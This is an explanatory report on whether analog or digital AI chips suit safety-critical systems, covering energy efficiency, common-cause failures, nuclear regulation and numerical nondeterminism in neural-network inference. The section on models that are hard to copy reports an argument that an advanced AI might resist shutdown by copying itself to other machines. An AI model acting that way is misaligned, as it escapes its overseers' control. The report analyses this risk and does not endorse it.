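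No analog AI chip appears to have approval for a safety function yet, although companies do not always publish such approvals. Mythic calls its technology "automotive-grade from day one", but this claim rests on Videantis, a digital processor company that it acquired in January 2026 and whose designs run in 30 million vehicles. The head of Videantis said in an interview that the company was ASIL-qualified and that a camera using its processor could support automatic emergency braking on less than 1 watt (Harold, 2026, *Mythic and Videantis*). Hailo, another maker of digital AI processors, also met an ASIL standard, according to *Functional Safety Solutions* (fschirrmeister, 2022), a blog post for the chip-design software company Cadence.

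The lack of approvals is weak evidence that analog chips could not be approved. Most of these chips are very new, and the Videantis camera project took two years even with a large car-parts supplier as a partner. But buyers who need an approved chip now will probably have to choose a digital one.

### The digital reply

Digital chips can also save energy by leaving the weights in memory. In digital in-memory computing, logic gates in or beside the memory cells multiply and add bits. In *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?*, Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst (2024) describe this method as deterministic and robust against noise, but as having a lower peak efficiency than analog computing.

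Axelera, a European company, sells chips of this type. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) quotes the company as saying that its design multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the results in 32 bits and matches FP32 accuracy in many applications without retraining. Axelera's Metis chip achieves 15 TOPS/W, according to a paper listed in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025). The EN100's 24 TOPS/W is only 1.6 times as high, and EnCharge has not said what precision its figure assumes.

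The choice of precision can change these comparisons a great deal. Nadalini and colleagues report that their analog chip is 5.94 times as efficient as a digital in-memory chip from 2023. To compare chips that use different formats, they multiply each chip's efficiency in TOPS/W by the number of input bits and the number of weight bits. Their chip has 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights, so its score is 57.5 × 8 × 4 = 1,840. For the digital chip, they use its 1-bit result, which gives a score of 310. But the same chip reaches 77 TOPS/W with 4-bit inputs and weights, for a score of 77 × 4 × 4 = 1,232. On that basis, the analog chip is only about 1.5 times as efficient.

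The analog chip has other advantages. It fits 12 times as many weights into the same area and keeps them when the power is off. It also uses an older manufacturing process, so a newer version might be more efficient. But Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that fully digital accelerators preserve the model's accuracy.

The table lists more figures, including those for two digital arrays from *A Review of SRAM-based Compute-in-Memory Circuits* (2024). The figures are for different precisions and different parts of the system, so small differences between them mean little.

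| Hardware | TOPS/W | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analog array, Nadalini and colleagues | 18.9 to 57.5 | Measured |
| Analog speech chip, Ambrogio and colleagues | up to 12.4 | Measured |
| Analog keyword chip | 33.6 to 136.2 | Measured, whole system |
| Analog EN100, EnCharge | about 24 | Company specifications |
| Analog MLX300, TetraMem | 50 to 80 | Design target |
| Analog technology, Mythic | 120 | Company claim |
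| Digital in-memory Metis, Axelera | 15 | Published chip result |
| Digital in-memory array, 22 nm process | 89 | Published result, array only |
| Digital in-memory array, 3 nm process, 12-bit | 32.5 | Published result, array only |

The type of network matters as well, mainly because of the converters. In the model that Sun and colleagues developed, one analog-to-digital conversion uses the energy

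E = (k₁b + k₂4^b)V²,

where b is the converter's number of bits, V is the supply voltage, and k₁ and k₂ are constants fitted to real converters. With 4-bit inputs, a column of 256 cells needs an 8-bit converter. At 0.9 V, each conversion then takes about 0.70 picojoules, or 2.7 femtojoules for each of the 256 products. A column of 16 cells needs only a 6-bit converter, but the cost per product rises to 31 femtojoules because fewer products share the conversion.

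Analog arrays therefore do best in layers where each output sums many products, such as ordinary image filters that combine all channels. Sun and colleagues found that small digital arrays did better in depthwise layers, which filter each channel separately and so sum only a few products per output. High precision also favours digital hardware, because the 4^b term becomes very large for high-precision converters.

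A 1.5-fold advantage in energy efficiency would rarely let an analog chip run a much larger model on the same battery. If a digital chip can run a sufficiently accurate model within an implant's power limit, the implant's designers have little reason to accept hardware variability. They have a much better reason if the digital chip would overheat the tissue or could only run a model that misses too many seizures.

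## The case that exact digital behaviour has hazards of its own

Exact digital behaviour may bring risks, although this report has so far treated it as a safety advantage that requires more energy. A digital system can handle one input correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly, a thousand identical devices can fail on the same day, and a system that always gives one answer may not show how close it came to giving another. Two further arguments are less connected to everyday engineering. Digital computers cannot solve some problems that an ideal analog machine could, and digital models are very easy to copy. Most of these concerns have some basis, but replacing a digital chip with an analog one would do little to address them.

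### Small changes with large effects

The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in June 1985 from a US government panel on computing for missile defence, made a classic argument against trusting software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why he expected the missile defence software to be untrustworthy, starting with why software is less reliable than the products of older engineering fields.

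Those older products are mostly analog systems, whose behaviour follows continuous functions over a broad operating range. Parnas wrote that such a system "can contain no hidden surprises", because a small change in its input always causes a correspondingly small change in its output. Engineers can analyse it mathematically and then test that its components stay within their normal range.

A digital system moves between separate states, and its behaviour in one state may reveal little about its behaviour in the next. Early digital systems had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have far more states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each type exhaustively. Software has a huge number of states and no such repetition, so Parnas thought neither method would work for it.

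The blog Wordyard (2007) illustrates his point with a radio's volume knob. If you know how loud the radio is at two settings, you can work out how loud it is in between. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because the volume could still rise and fall sharply between the two settings. Engineers also need a limit on how steeply the output can change. If they test at intervals of h, every untested input lies within h/2 of a tested one. If the output also never changes by more than L units per unit of input, the output at any untested input lies within L × h/2 of a result they have seen. For a knob that adds at most 10 decibels per step, testing at every step determines the volume everywhere to within 5 decibels.

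Integer overflow can make software treat a very high total as a negative one. Suppose a bedside monitor has three inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, and stores their weighted total in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In INT8 format, the largest weight and the largest input are both 127, so a patient with all three signs at their worst should get a total of 3 × 127 × 127 = 48,387. This is too large for 16 bits, and ordinary integer arithmetic wraps it round to −17,149. The monitor therefore works for patients whose totals stay within the limit but raises no alarm for the sickest. An analog circuit that ran out of range would normally stay near its maximum, so the alarm would sound.

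Designers can easily prevent this failure by using a wider accumulator, or one that also stops at its maximum, but only if they anticipate it. Tests on moderately ill patients would not reveal it.

Parnas's argument is much weaker for neural networks, because a classifier's decision jumps from one class to another on any hardware, as the monitor's alarm jumps at its threshold. Parnas would have classed an analog monitor as a hybrid system, with continuous parts and some components that jump between states. He thought engineers could verify many hybrids by analysing each state separately, if there were few states. But many networks apply a function between layers that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. Even 100 such units have 2^100 conceivable combinations of states, or about 10^30.

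A tiny numerical disturbance can change a language model's choice at any word. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so digital rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the recipe may then change too. Analog noise could have the same effect and is usually much larger than rounding error.

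A network's output can be continuous and still very steep. If each of ten layers can double a small change, the whole network can multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024. The limit of L × h/2 still holds, but with such a large L it barely constrains the output on untested inputs. This steepness comes from the trained weights, so an analog chip running the same weights has it too.

Parnas's remarks on hardware even support the case for digital chips to some extent. A digital AI processor consists largely of identical multipliers, and he thought this kind of repetition made computer hardware reliable. The program that runs a network is fairly repetitive too, since it performs the same multiplications and additions over and over. Most of the complicated code is outside the network. It reads sensors, schedules work and installs updates, and an analog chip needs much of it as well.

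His argument better supports a simple analog circuit with no software, such as one that sounds an alarm whenever blood oxygen falls below a fixed level. Nuclear power plants have used simple analog circuits as backups for computers.

### Copies that fail together

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down when they become unsafe. It has several redundant channels, so one broken part cannot disable it. Redundancy works well as long as the channels fail independently.

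Suppose a reactor's shutdown system has three channels and acts when at least two of them signal for a shutdown. Each channel fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, two or more channels fail together about 3 × (1/1,000)² of the time, or 3 times in a million. Now suppose all three channels run the same program, and a mistake in it disables them all 1 time in 10,000. The system then fails about 103 times in a million, almost always because of the shared mistake, so adding more channels that run the same program would hardly reduce the failure rate.

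A backup with a different design would help a great deal. If the main system fails about 1 time in 10,000 and the backup independently fails 1 time in 100, both fail together about once in a million times. Independence is a best case, because separately designed systems may have trouble with the same difficult situations.

The shared mistake is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several copies or safeguards at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides reviewers in assessing this risk in digital controls, and it includes identical copies of software among the possible causes. A design fault can go undetected in every test and then, under unusual conditions, affect all the redundant channels together. It may stop them from acting in an emergency, or make them act when there is none.

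The NRC considers it impossible to test digital control systems fully, except for a few simple designs. It also holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, although engineers can still work out their consequences. The 1 in 10,000 figure in the example would therefore be hard to establish for a real plant.

US design rules require diversity as well as redundancy. To the extent practical, designers of protection systems must use techniques such as "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation". Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, for example, has a computer-based primary protection system and a hardwired secondary system that runs no software.

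Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1993 policy on digital controls, a plant needed a diverse means of protection wherever a shared fault could disable a safety function. The diverse means could perform the same function or a different one. In May 2023, the Commission approved a more flexible version that gives more weight to the size of the risk.

The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (instrumentation and control) requires applicants to assess the whole plant's defences and analyse each potential common-cause failure. They must then show that they can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that it does not pose a significant risk. They must provide a diverse backup only when the risk is significant and they have not shown that other measures are adequate.

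The backup can be automatic or manual and does not have to be analog. It can be equipment without a formal safety classification if its quality is high enough. But the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to defeat both systems. Unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative, the control room must also have independent and diverse displays and controls that let operators start critical safety functions by hand.

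This remains the Commission's policy. The NRC's proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), would require designers of safety systems to address common-cause failures from any source, not just software. On 1 September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 30 October as the planned date for the final rule.

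In November 2026, the NRC also proposed changes to its guidance on digital upgrades. Some plant operators had thought the old wording barred them from installing digital reactor protection systems under a procedure that allows changes without prior approval. The NRC said this impression was mistaken and that it wanted to encourage such upgrades, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). The proposal is open for comment until about 20 December. So nuclear regulators take shared digital faults very seriously, but they respond by analysing the design and adding backups where necessary, not by keeping plants analog.

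Identical AI devices can fail together. Every INT8 monitor misses the alarm for the third patient in the earlier table, so a hospital that took a majority vote of three of them would miss it too. A faulty software update can also affect every device that installs it.

Analog chips do a little better with this patient, whose exact score is 0.002. If their errors are independent and as often positive as negative, slightly more than half of the chips will sound the alarm. A hospital could also average the scores of several chips, which divides the typical error by the square root of the number of chips. But if each weight is typically off by 3 per cent, one chip's score is typically off by about 0.010, and it would take 100 chips to reduce this to 0.001. A single FP32 chip would also sound the alarm for this patient.

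Differences between analog chips give no protection to a patient whose score is far from the threshold. If the model gives a very ill elderly patient a score of −0.3 because its training data included too few elderly patients, every properly working analog chip will also fail to raise an alarm, since the chips have the same intended weights and often the same type of sensor. A hot day could even shift all their scores in the same direction. A second analog chip running the same model would be a poor backup by the NRC's standard, because the same mistake could make both fail.

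Common-cause failures are older than digital control. By early 1969, when protection systems relied mainly on relays and analog instruments, US regulators had asked reactor manufacturers to look for them.

A hospital would get much more protection from a backup that reaches its decision differently, such as a fixed rule for low blood oxygen with its own sensor. The rule could run on a digital chip. A hardwired circuit would have the added advantage of sharing no software with the main monitor. An analog neural network would lose part of that advantage because it has its own digital controller and software.

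### What a single answer hides

A language model computes probabilities for possible next words, and its software then chooses one. In greedy decoding, the software always chooses the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same reply as long as the arithmetic is repeatable. In sampling, it draws words at random according to their probabilities, so the reply can differ each time.

Joshi and colleagues argue that a single fixed reply misleads evaluators about how a model behaves. In their experiments, models that appeared perfectly reliable on standard prompts failed substantially more often when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. Tests with fixed replies also underestimated the risk of harmful output, because rare dangerous replies appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompts.

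Suppose a hospital chatbot, when sampled, answers a question about dosage safely 98 per cent of the time and dangerously 2 per cent of the time. If greedy decoding produces the safe answer, a thousand test runs will all produce it. With sampling, 149 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

If the chatbot always uses greedy decoding, no patient who types exactly this question will get the dangerous answer. But patients use their own words, and a small change in wording could make the dangerous answer the more probable one. The 2 per cent is a useful warning that the safe answer may not be stable, and anyone who sees only the fixed reply will miss it.

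Joshi and colleagues add that deterministic models make attacks easier to repeat. Once an attacker finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards, that prompt will keep working and should also work on identical copies of the model. But random replies offer only limited protection, because an attacker can try again. A prompt that works 10 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of working at least once in 22 attempts.

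Engineers can measure how much a model's answers vary without giving up repeatability. Digital computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An engineer can run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds and count the dangerous answers. If the hardware's arithmetic is repeatable, the engineer can replay any of those answers by reusing its seed.

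The distinctions that Joshi and colleagues draw also support this approach. They separate deliberate sampling from variation that arises by accident in the hardware and software, and describe three types of stability:

- Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output.
- Distributional reproducibility means that the probabilities of different outputs stay the same, although individual outputs may differ.
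- Semantic stability means that the meaning or practical result stays the same, even if the wording changes.

They want AI developers to prioritize the second and third, but they consider bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging and some audits. They also want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numerical noise. Analog variation is mostly such noise. A doctor can't learn how uncertain a diagnosis is from chip A's errors, and if the model is confident and wrong on chip A, it will probably be confident and wrong on chip B too.

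Analog noise could still serve as a source of random numbers for sampling. Engineers would have to check that the noise had the right statistical properties, and they would have to record each number if they wanted to replay the run. Energy use is a more practical argument for analog hardware. Generating a hundred replies takes roughly a hundred times the energy of generating one, so a more efficient chip could generate more replies on the same battery.

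### Problems that no digital computer can solve

Kiener and colleagues point out that digital computers can produce false results in some cases where an idealised analog machine would not. They cite work by Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok. Kutyniok also co-wrote the ethics paper.

The work concerns inverse problems, in which a computer reconstructs something from indirect measurements. An MRI scanner, for example, records radio signals from the body, and a computer turns them into an image. To shorten the scan, engineers may take fewer measurements than the image has unknown values. If x is the image, y is the list of measurements and the matrix A describes how the scanner turns one into the other, then y is approximately Ax. Many different images fit the same measurements, so the computer needs a rule for choosing among them. A common rule is to

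minimise |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N|, subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε,

where N is the number of unknown values and ε is the permitted mismatch between image and measurements. This rule favours solutions in which most values are zero, which suits many medical images after a change of format.

In 2023, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok proved that when ε is small, no Turing machine can compute the solution to every instance of this problem of a given size. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, with unlimited time and memory. It computes a real number if, for every whole number k, it can produce a fraction within 2^−k of that number. In fact, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain fixed level for every instance.

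The theorem assumes that there are fewer measurements than unknowns, and that the algorithm must accept any A as well as any y and work in the worst case. The entries of A and y are real numbers, which the machine can read to any finite number of digits.

A small example with one measurement and two unknowns shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1,

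where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. If a₁ is larger, the solution is x₁ = 1/a₁ and x₂ = 0. If a₂ is larger, it is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1/a₂.

Suppose a machine has read a thousand digits of each number and found both equal to 1 so far. A later digit could still make either number the larger one, and the correct answer would be almost exactly (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. These points are about 1.41 apart, so if the machine answers now, it must be wrong by about 0.7 or more in at least one case. Reading a million digits first would not remove this problem. If the machine instead waits until it finds a difference, it will never answer when the numbers are exactly equal.

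An ideal analog machine avoids this problem. Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Steve Smale devised a mathematical model, now called the BSS machine, that stores real numbers with all their infinitely many digits and can compare two of them, such as a₁ and a₂, in a single step. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok later proved that BSS machines can solve the general class of inverse problems as well.

But nobody can build a BSS machine. Kiener and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is an open question how closely practical analog computers can approximate one. Analog computers are unlikely to come close at the point where the digital machine fails. An analog circuit could represent a₁ and a₂ by two voltages, but if the difference between them is smaller than the noise, the comparison is little better than chance. Ordinary 64-bit digital arithmetic can distinguish numbers near 1 that differ by about 2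 parts in 10^16. Analog memory cells often have errors of around 1 per cent, so an analog chip would get many more close comparisons wrong.

In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces the power of a broad class of analog machines to that of a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and is weaker than a Turing machine. This removes the theoretical advantage that the BSS model seemed to give analog hardware. It does not prove digital computers superior, because real ones also have limited memory.

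The theorem rules out an algorithm that is guaranteed to work for every possible A and y, but a particular scanner may never come near the difficult cases, so the theorem also does not imply that hospital scanners produce false images. If engineers know that a₁ is 1.2 and a₂ is 0.9, any computer can find the answer. In the difficult cases, both candidate solutions fit the measurement almost perfectly, and their totals are almost equal. A digital program can detect such a near-tie and warn the doctor. The hospital then needs another measurement to find out which image is right, because exact arithmetic would only show which of the two satisfies the rule by a tiny margin.

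Boche, Fono and Kutyniok have since extended their argument to the law. According to Kiener and colleagues, the three define algorithmic transparency mathematically, as a precondition for trustworthy AI, and show that whether a system can achieve it may depend on the model of computation. The same reply applies here, since a regulator can only certify machines that exist.

### Models that are hard to copy

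The last argument concerns the control of very powerful AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls digital models immortal because they can run on any suitable hardware and so survive the loss of any one machine. An analog network that learned to exploit the quirks of its own chip would be mortal, because its knowledge would be lost with the chip. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that another analog computer could gain this knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which is slow. Thousands of identical digital models can instead study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

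Hinton sees this mainly as a reason digital AI may overtake human intelligence, but Kiener and colleagues also see a safety benefit in analog hardware. A highly advanced AI might try to avoid being switched off by copying itself to other computers, which would be much harder if its weights worked properly on only one chip. Merging several analog models into a more capable one would also be harder.

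The risk that a model will be copied or spread is different from the risk that it will behave unreliably. A bedside monitor will not copy itself across the internet, so making it unable to do so does not help the patient. Preventing copying can even conflict with improving reliability, because a model that no other chip can run exactly is harder to steal or spread, but investigators also cannot reproduce its mistakes on another chip. The benefit is even smaller for an analog chip whose weights come from a digitally trained network, since anyone with access to the original file can copy it like any other digital model.

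## Whether digital AI hardware gives the same answer every time

The case for digital hardware depends on every copy of a system computing the same outputs as the copy that engineers tested, but in practice this often doesn't happen. Two healthy chips of the same type normally agree to the last bit if they run the same software on the same amount of work. But a different processor, a different software library or a busier server can change the last digits of a result, and occasionally the decision. A small share of chips also make arithmetic mistakes without warning.

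### Why the order of addition matters

Because a digital chip rounds its results, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) illustrate this in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* with an imaginary format that keeps only one significant digit. If a chip using this format calculates 7 + 4 − 5 by adding 7 and 4 first, it gets 11, rounds this to 10, and ends up with 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1, and adding 7 gives the correct answer, 6.

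FP32 has the same problem with bigger numbers. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. If a chip adds 1 to 16,777,216, it rounds the result back down, so adding 1 twice still gives 16,777,216. If it adds the two 1s together first, it gets 16,777,218.

The layers of a neural network consist of sums like these, often with thousands of terms, and the order in which the terms are added depends partly on the processor. Most processors add several numbers at once. A processor with 256-bit instructions can keep eight FP32 running totals, and one with 512-bit instructions can keep sixteen, so the two round at different points.

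The software also affects the order. A software library usually has several kernels, or small programs that run on the chip, for the same operation. The software that Schlögl and colleagues studied timed these kernels on graphics processors (GPUs) when it started and chose the fastest, so tiny differences in timing could change its choice. When the researchers ran the same model on the same image in 33 fresh sessions on one GPU, the software used six different sequences of kernels and produced four different outputs.

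Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch. The software may split a long sum into pieces to use the whole chip when there is only one request, but leave each sum in one piece when there are many. *Detent* (2026) describes several such choices that language-model software makes based on batch size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

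The company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. When the company kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's conclusion that hosted language models' answers vary mainly because server load changes, whatever type of processor the models use.

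A bedside monitor with its own chip handles one patient at a time, so its batch size never changes. Many systems in cars and aircraft also have a fixed batch size. If a hospital sent all its patients' readings to a shared server, the batch size would vary again, and the same readings could produce different answers.

### How much the outputs differ

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 with GPUs. With the same software version, model and input, the configurations produced up to 26 different outputs. Each CPU gave the same output every time, but on the GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs changed from run to run.

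These differences rarely changed the predicted label, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal them. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, a model classified a picture as a shirt with 98.742348 per cent confidence on two Intel processors and 98.742346 per cent on an AMD processor. But for an input close to the boundary between two classes, the model predicted "shirt" on the Intel processors and "coat" on the AMD processor, each with a confidence of almost exactly 50 per cent.

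Attackers can search for inputs whose results change with small rounding differences. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes specially built images that a network might label "cat" with one mathematical library and "dog" with another. Rounding differences can also undermine proofs about a network if those proofs assume exact arithmetic.

*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, a 2026 paper on medical image models, likewise explains that a numerical difference is harmless when the leading diagnosis is well ahead of the next one, but becomes visible when it changes which diagnosis ranks first.

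For the bedside monitor, changing the order of addition in FP32 would move the score by no more than about one ten-millionth, so only a patient whose exact score is that close to zero could get a different decision. With analog weights that are off by 3 per cent, any score within about 0.015 of zero could lead to a different decision, a range more than 100,000 times as wide. The gap between digital and analog is smaller for deep networks, where rounding differences can grow from layer to layer.

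Rounding can also change a language model's next word, as in the earlier recipe example. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave the possible next words different scores on three software and hardware set-ups, and on one of them a different word scored highest.

Some differences between platforms come from programming errors. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the outputs of 87,840 models on several makes of AI hardware. The share that differed from the baseline ranged from 0.2 per cent on AMD hardware to 14.1 per cent on a Mac. Rounding was one cause, but the researchers also found an image-processing operation that appeared to give wrong results on one platform. Always adding numbers in the same order would not correct such an error.

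### Why INT8 can be more repeatable than FP32

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards, inexpensive computers with ARM processors of three different designs. When all four boards used the same software backend, which carries out the arithmetic, their FP32 outputs for 1,000 photographs matched exactly.

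Switching the backend on one board changed all 1,000 FP32 outputs but none of the predicted labels. On average, the old and new outputs agreed in about 15 of their 23 fraction bits, or to roughly one part in 30,000. When the researchers quantised the classifier to INT8, its outputs were identical on every board and with both backends.

The researchers then tested two larger classifiers, with 500 photographs each, on two boards that use different instructions to multiply 8-bit numbers. Every INT8 output matched. For 50 of the photographs, they also compared the numbers passed between layers, and these matched too.

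The chip gets the same total in any order because adding whole numbers requires no rounding. The product of two INT8 numbers is never larger than 128 × 128 = 16,384, and a 32-bit accumulator can hold totals up to 2,147,483,647. It can therefore add 131,071 such products without overflowing, far more than these classifiers need.

Lower precision can therefore make results more repeatable, but using fewer bits does not guarantee it. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier in three floating-point formats on a set of CPUs, they found three different outputs with 16 bits, nine with 32 bits and four with 64 bits. INT8 is more repeatable because its sums are exact.

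INT8 also gives different answers from FP32. In the ARM study, quantisation changed the predicted label for 27 of the 1,000 photographs in the small test, mostly ones where the classifier's confidence was already low. It changed 40 and 34 of 500 labels for the two larger classifiers. The changed labels were the same on both boards, so the processor did not cause them. A manufacturer that tests a monitor in FP32 and sells it in INT8 will get repeatable results, but from a slightly different model than the one it tested.

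### When integer arithmetic still varies

Some older x86 processors, the type found in most PCs and servers, add products of 8-bit numbers in pairs and store each pair's total in only 16 bits. Any total above 32,767 is reduced to 32,767. Suppose the processor has to add the products 18,000, 18,900, −9,000 and −9,000, which total 18,900. If it pairs the two positive products, it cuts their total from 36,900 to 32,767 and ends with 14,767. If it pairs each positive product with a negative one, neither total exceeds the limit and it gets 18,900.

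An accumulator that stops at its maximum can prevent a very high score from turning negative, as in the earlier overflow example, but it can also make the total depend on the order of addition. Newer x86 processors can avoid this problem by adding the products directly in 32 bits. For older ones, Intel's documentation recommends halving the weights. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra base their account of x86 on this documentation and ran their own tests only on ARM.

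Dynamic quantisation causes a different problem. It chooses the scale for converting inputs to INT8 while the model is running, often from the largest value in the whole batch. The third patient in the monitor example has inputs of 0.484 and 0.6. If the monitor processes this patient alone, the largest input is 0.6, the two inputs become 102 and 127, and the total is

127 × 102 − 102 × 127 = 0,

so the alarm stays silent. If it processes the first patient in the same batch, the largest input is 0.8. The third patient's inputs then become 77 and 95, and the total is

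127 × 77 − 102 × 95 = 89,

so the alarm sounds. One patient's alarm would depend on another patient's heart rate.

In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured this effect in a model that converts text into lists of numbers. Its dynamic INT8 outputs changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts in the batch. Engineers can avoid this by setting the scales before the system goes into use and not changing them afterward.

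Even with exact sums, a model's output can vary if the model returns to floating point afterwards. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran an INT8 language model on one GPU and swapped one kernel for another meant to do the same job. With either kernel, the model produced the same text again after a restart, but all 64 texts in the largest test differed between the two kernels.

The differences came from rounding after the integer sums, not from the sums themselves. The chip multiplies each total by two scales, one for the inputs and one for the weights. One kernel can multiply the total by the first scale and then the second, while another multiplies the scales together first, so the two may round differently. When Chen changed the scales to powers of two, which a chip can multiply by without this rounding, the kernels agreed in every layer and on every text in the repeated tests. Chen made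 this change to find the cause and does not recommend it as a tested remedy for products.

The changed words were mostly ones where the model's top two choices were nearly tied. When a changed word was compared with an unchanged one, the gap between the top two choices was smaller for the changed word about 94 per cent of the time.

In *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7*, Anderson (2021) described integer results that differed between phone drivers, the software that connects programs to the chip. Anderson pointed out that auditors may need to replay a car's decisions exactly, and that carmakers would then have to keep track of every version of the driver software. To get the same bits everywhere, engineers have to use whole numbers and also specify the rounding, the size of every accumulator and the treatment of overflow.

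### A precision mismatch in a deployed model

Rounding differences also contributed to a 2025 fault in Anthropic's widely used Claude models. Anthropic runs these models on several types of hardware, including TPUs, which are AI processors designed by Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the fault partly to mismatched precision on the TPUs.

Claude computed the probabilities of possible next words in a 16-bit format. To save time, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two operations could then give different results for which word was most probable, and the most probable word sometimes disappeared from the list of choices. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

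In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

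Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline in quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company withdrew the change in September. It then switched to an exact method and ran more operations in 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

This case weakens the argument that engineers can always replay a digital failure. They could replay this one only after finding the conditions that triggered it, which included their own debugging tools. But the fault did not come from differences between individual chips, and once engineers had isolated it, they could reproduce it with a short program.

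### What repeatability costs

The simplest way to get repeatable answers is to keep the chip type and software the same and record the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested language models on Nvidia GPUs under these conditions and found that repeated runs normally matched bit for bit. Results also matched across different cards of the same GPU model, even when the cards came from two cloud companies.

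In Cankaya's tests, the results often changed with the number of requests in a batch but never with the text of the other requests. A server therefore needs to log only one extra number, the batch size, each time it runs the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced every bit of a GPU's calculation on an ordinary CPU, so an investigator may not need the same hardware.

The exception was a kernel used for some quantised models. In this kernel, parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Engineers cannot reproduce that order from a log of the batch size, but they can avoid the problem by choosing another kernel, as Cankaya did.

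Logging helps investigators replay an answer but does not stop the answer from changing with server load. Engineers can prevent that change by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested such kernels in SGLang, a program for running language models. In one test of 50 trials, the ordinary version gave 18 different outputs, while the batch-invariant version gave the same output every time.

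These kernels are slower because they cannot choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab's original version was 61.5 per cent slower than ordinary software, and LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. The slowdown can also affect users who do not need repeatability. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one required a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server produced 56 per cent fewer words per second.

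Newer methods keep the fast kernels and control the batch instead. *CoRun* (2026) fills incomplete batches with padding, so the batch shape and the software settings that depend on it stay the same. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and found that this added far less delay than batch-invariant kernels.

Integer-only inference replaces even the operations between layers with integer calculations or lookup tables. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, a small language model run this way gave exactly the same output on an Apple processor and an AMD one. In a separate test, its top-ranked word matched the floating-point model's at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties.

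| Method | What can change without affecting the output | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, LMSYS | Batch size | 24 to 46% more time with the two faster versions |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, *BlockLock* | Batch size | More than double the delay |
| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | Other requests in the batch | 5.4 to 6.9% more delay |
| INT8 image classifiers, ARM study | ARM processor design | 2.7 to 5 times as fast as FP32 on the newer board, but 7 to 8% of labels changed |
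| Integer-only language model | Processor type and number of machines | No speed advantage over floating point claimed |

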